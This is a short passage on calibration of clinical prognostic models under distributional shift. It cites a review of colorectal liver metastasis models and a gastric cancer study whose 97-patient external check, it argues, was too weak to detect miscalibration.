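The paper's title indicates that using models such as TabPFN did not by itself ensure well-calibrated risks. Using engineered features doesn't ensure them either, because a change in prevalence affects any model that learned the earlier prevalence.

Many studies don't assess calibration. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) cites a review of models for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. Nearly all the studies in that review reported how well their models ranked patients, but fewer than half assessed calibration. The paper also tested models on cohorts from several countries and found that calibration depended heavily on how closely the new patients resembled the training patients.

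When studies check calibration at another hospital, the test may be too easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues found no significant miscalibration in their combined gastric cancer model at the second hospital (P = 0.441), but with 97 patients, the test can miss substantial errors. The share of good responders was also 29.9% in both the training set and the second hospital, so the study could not show how accurate the predicted risks would be at a hospital with a different share.
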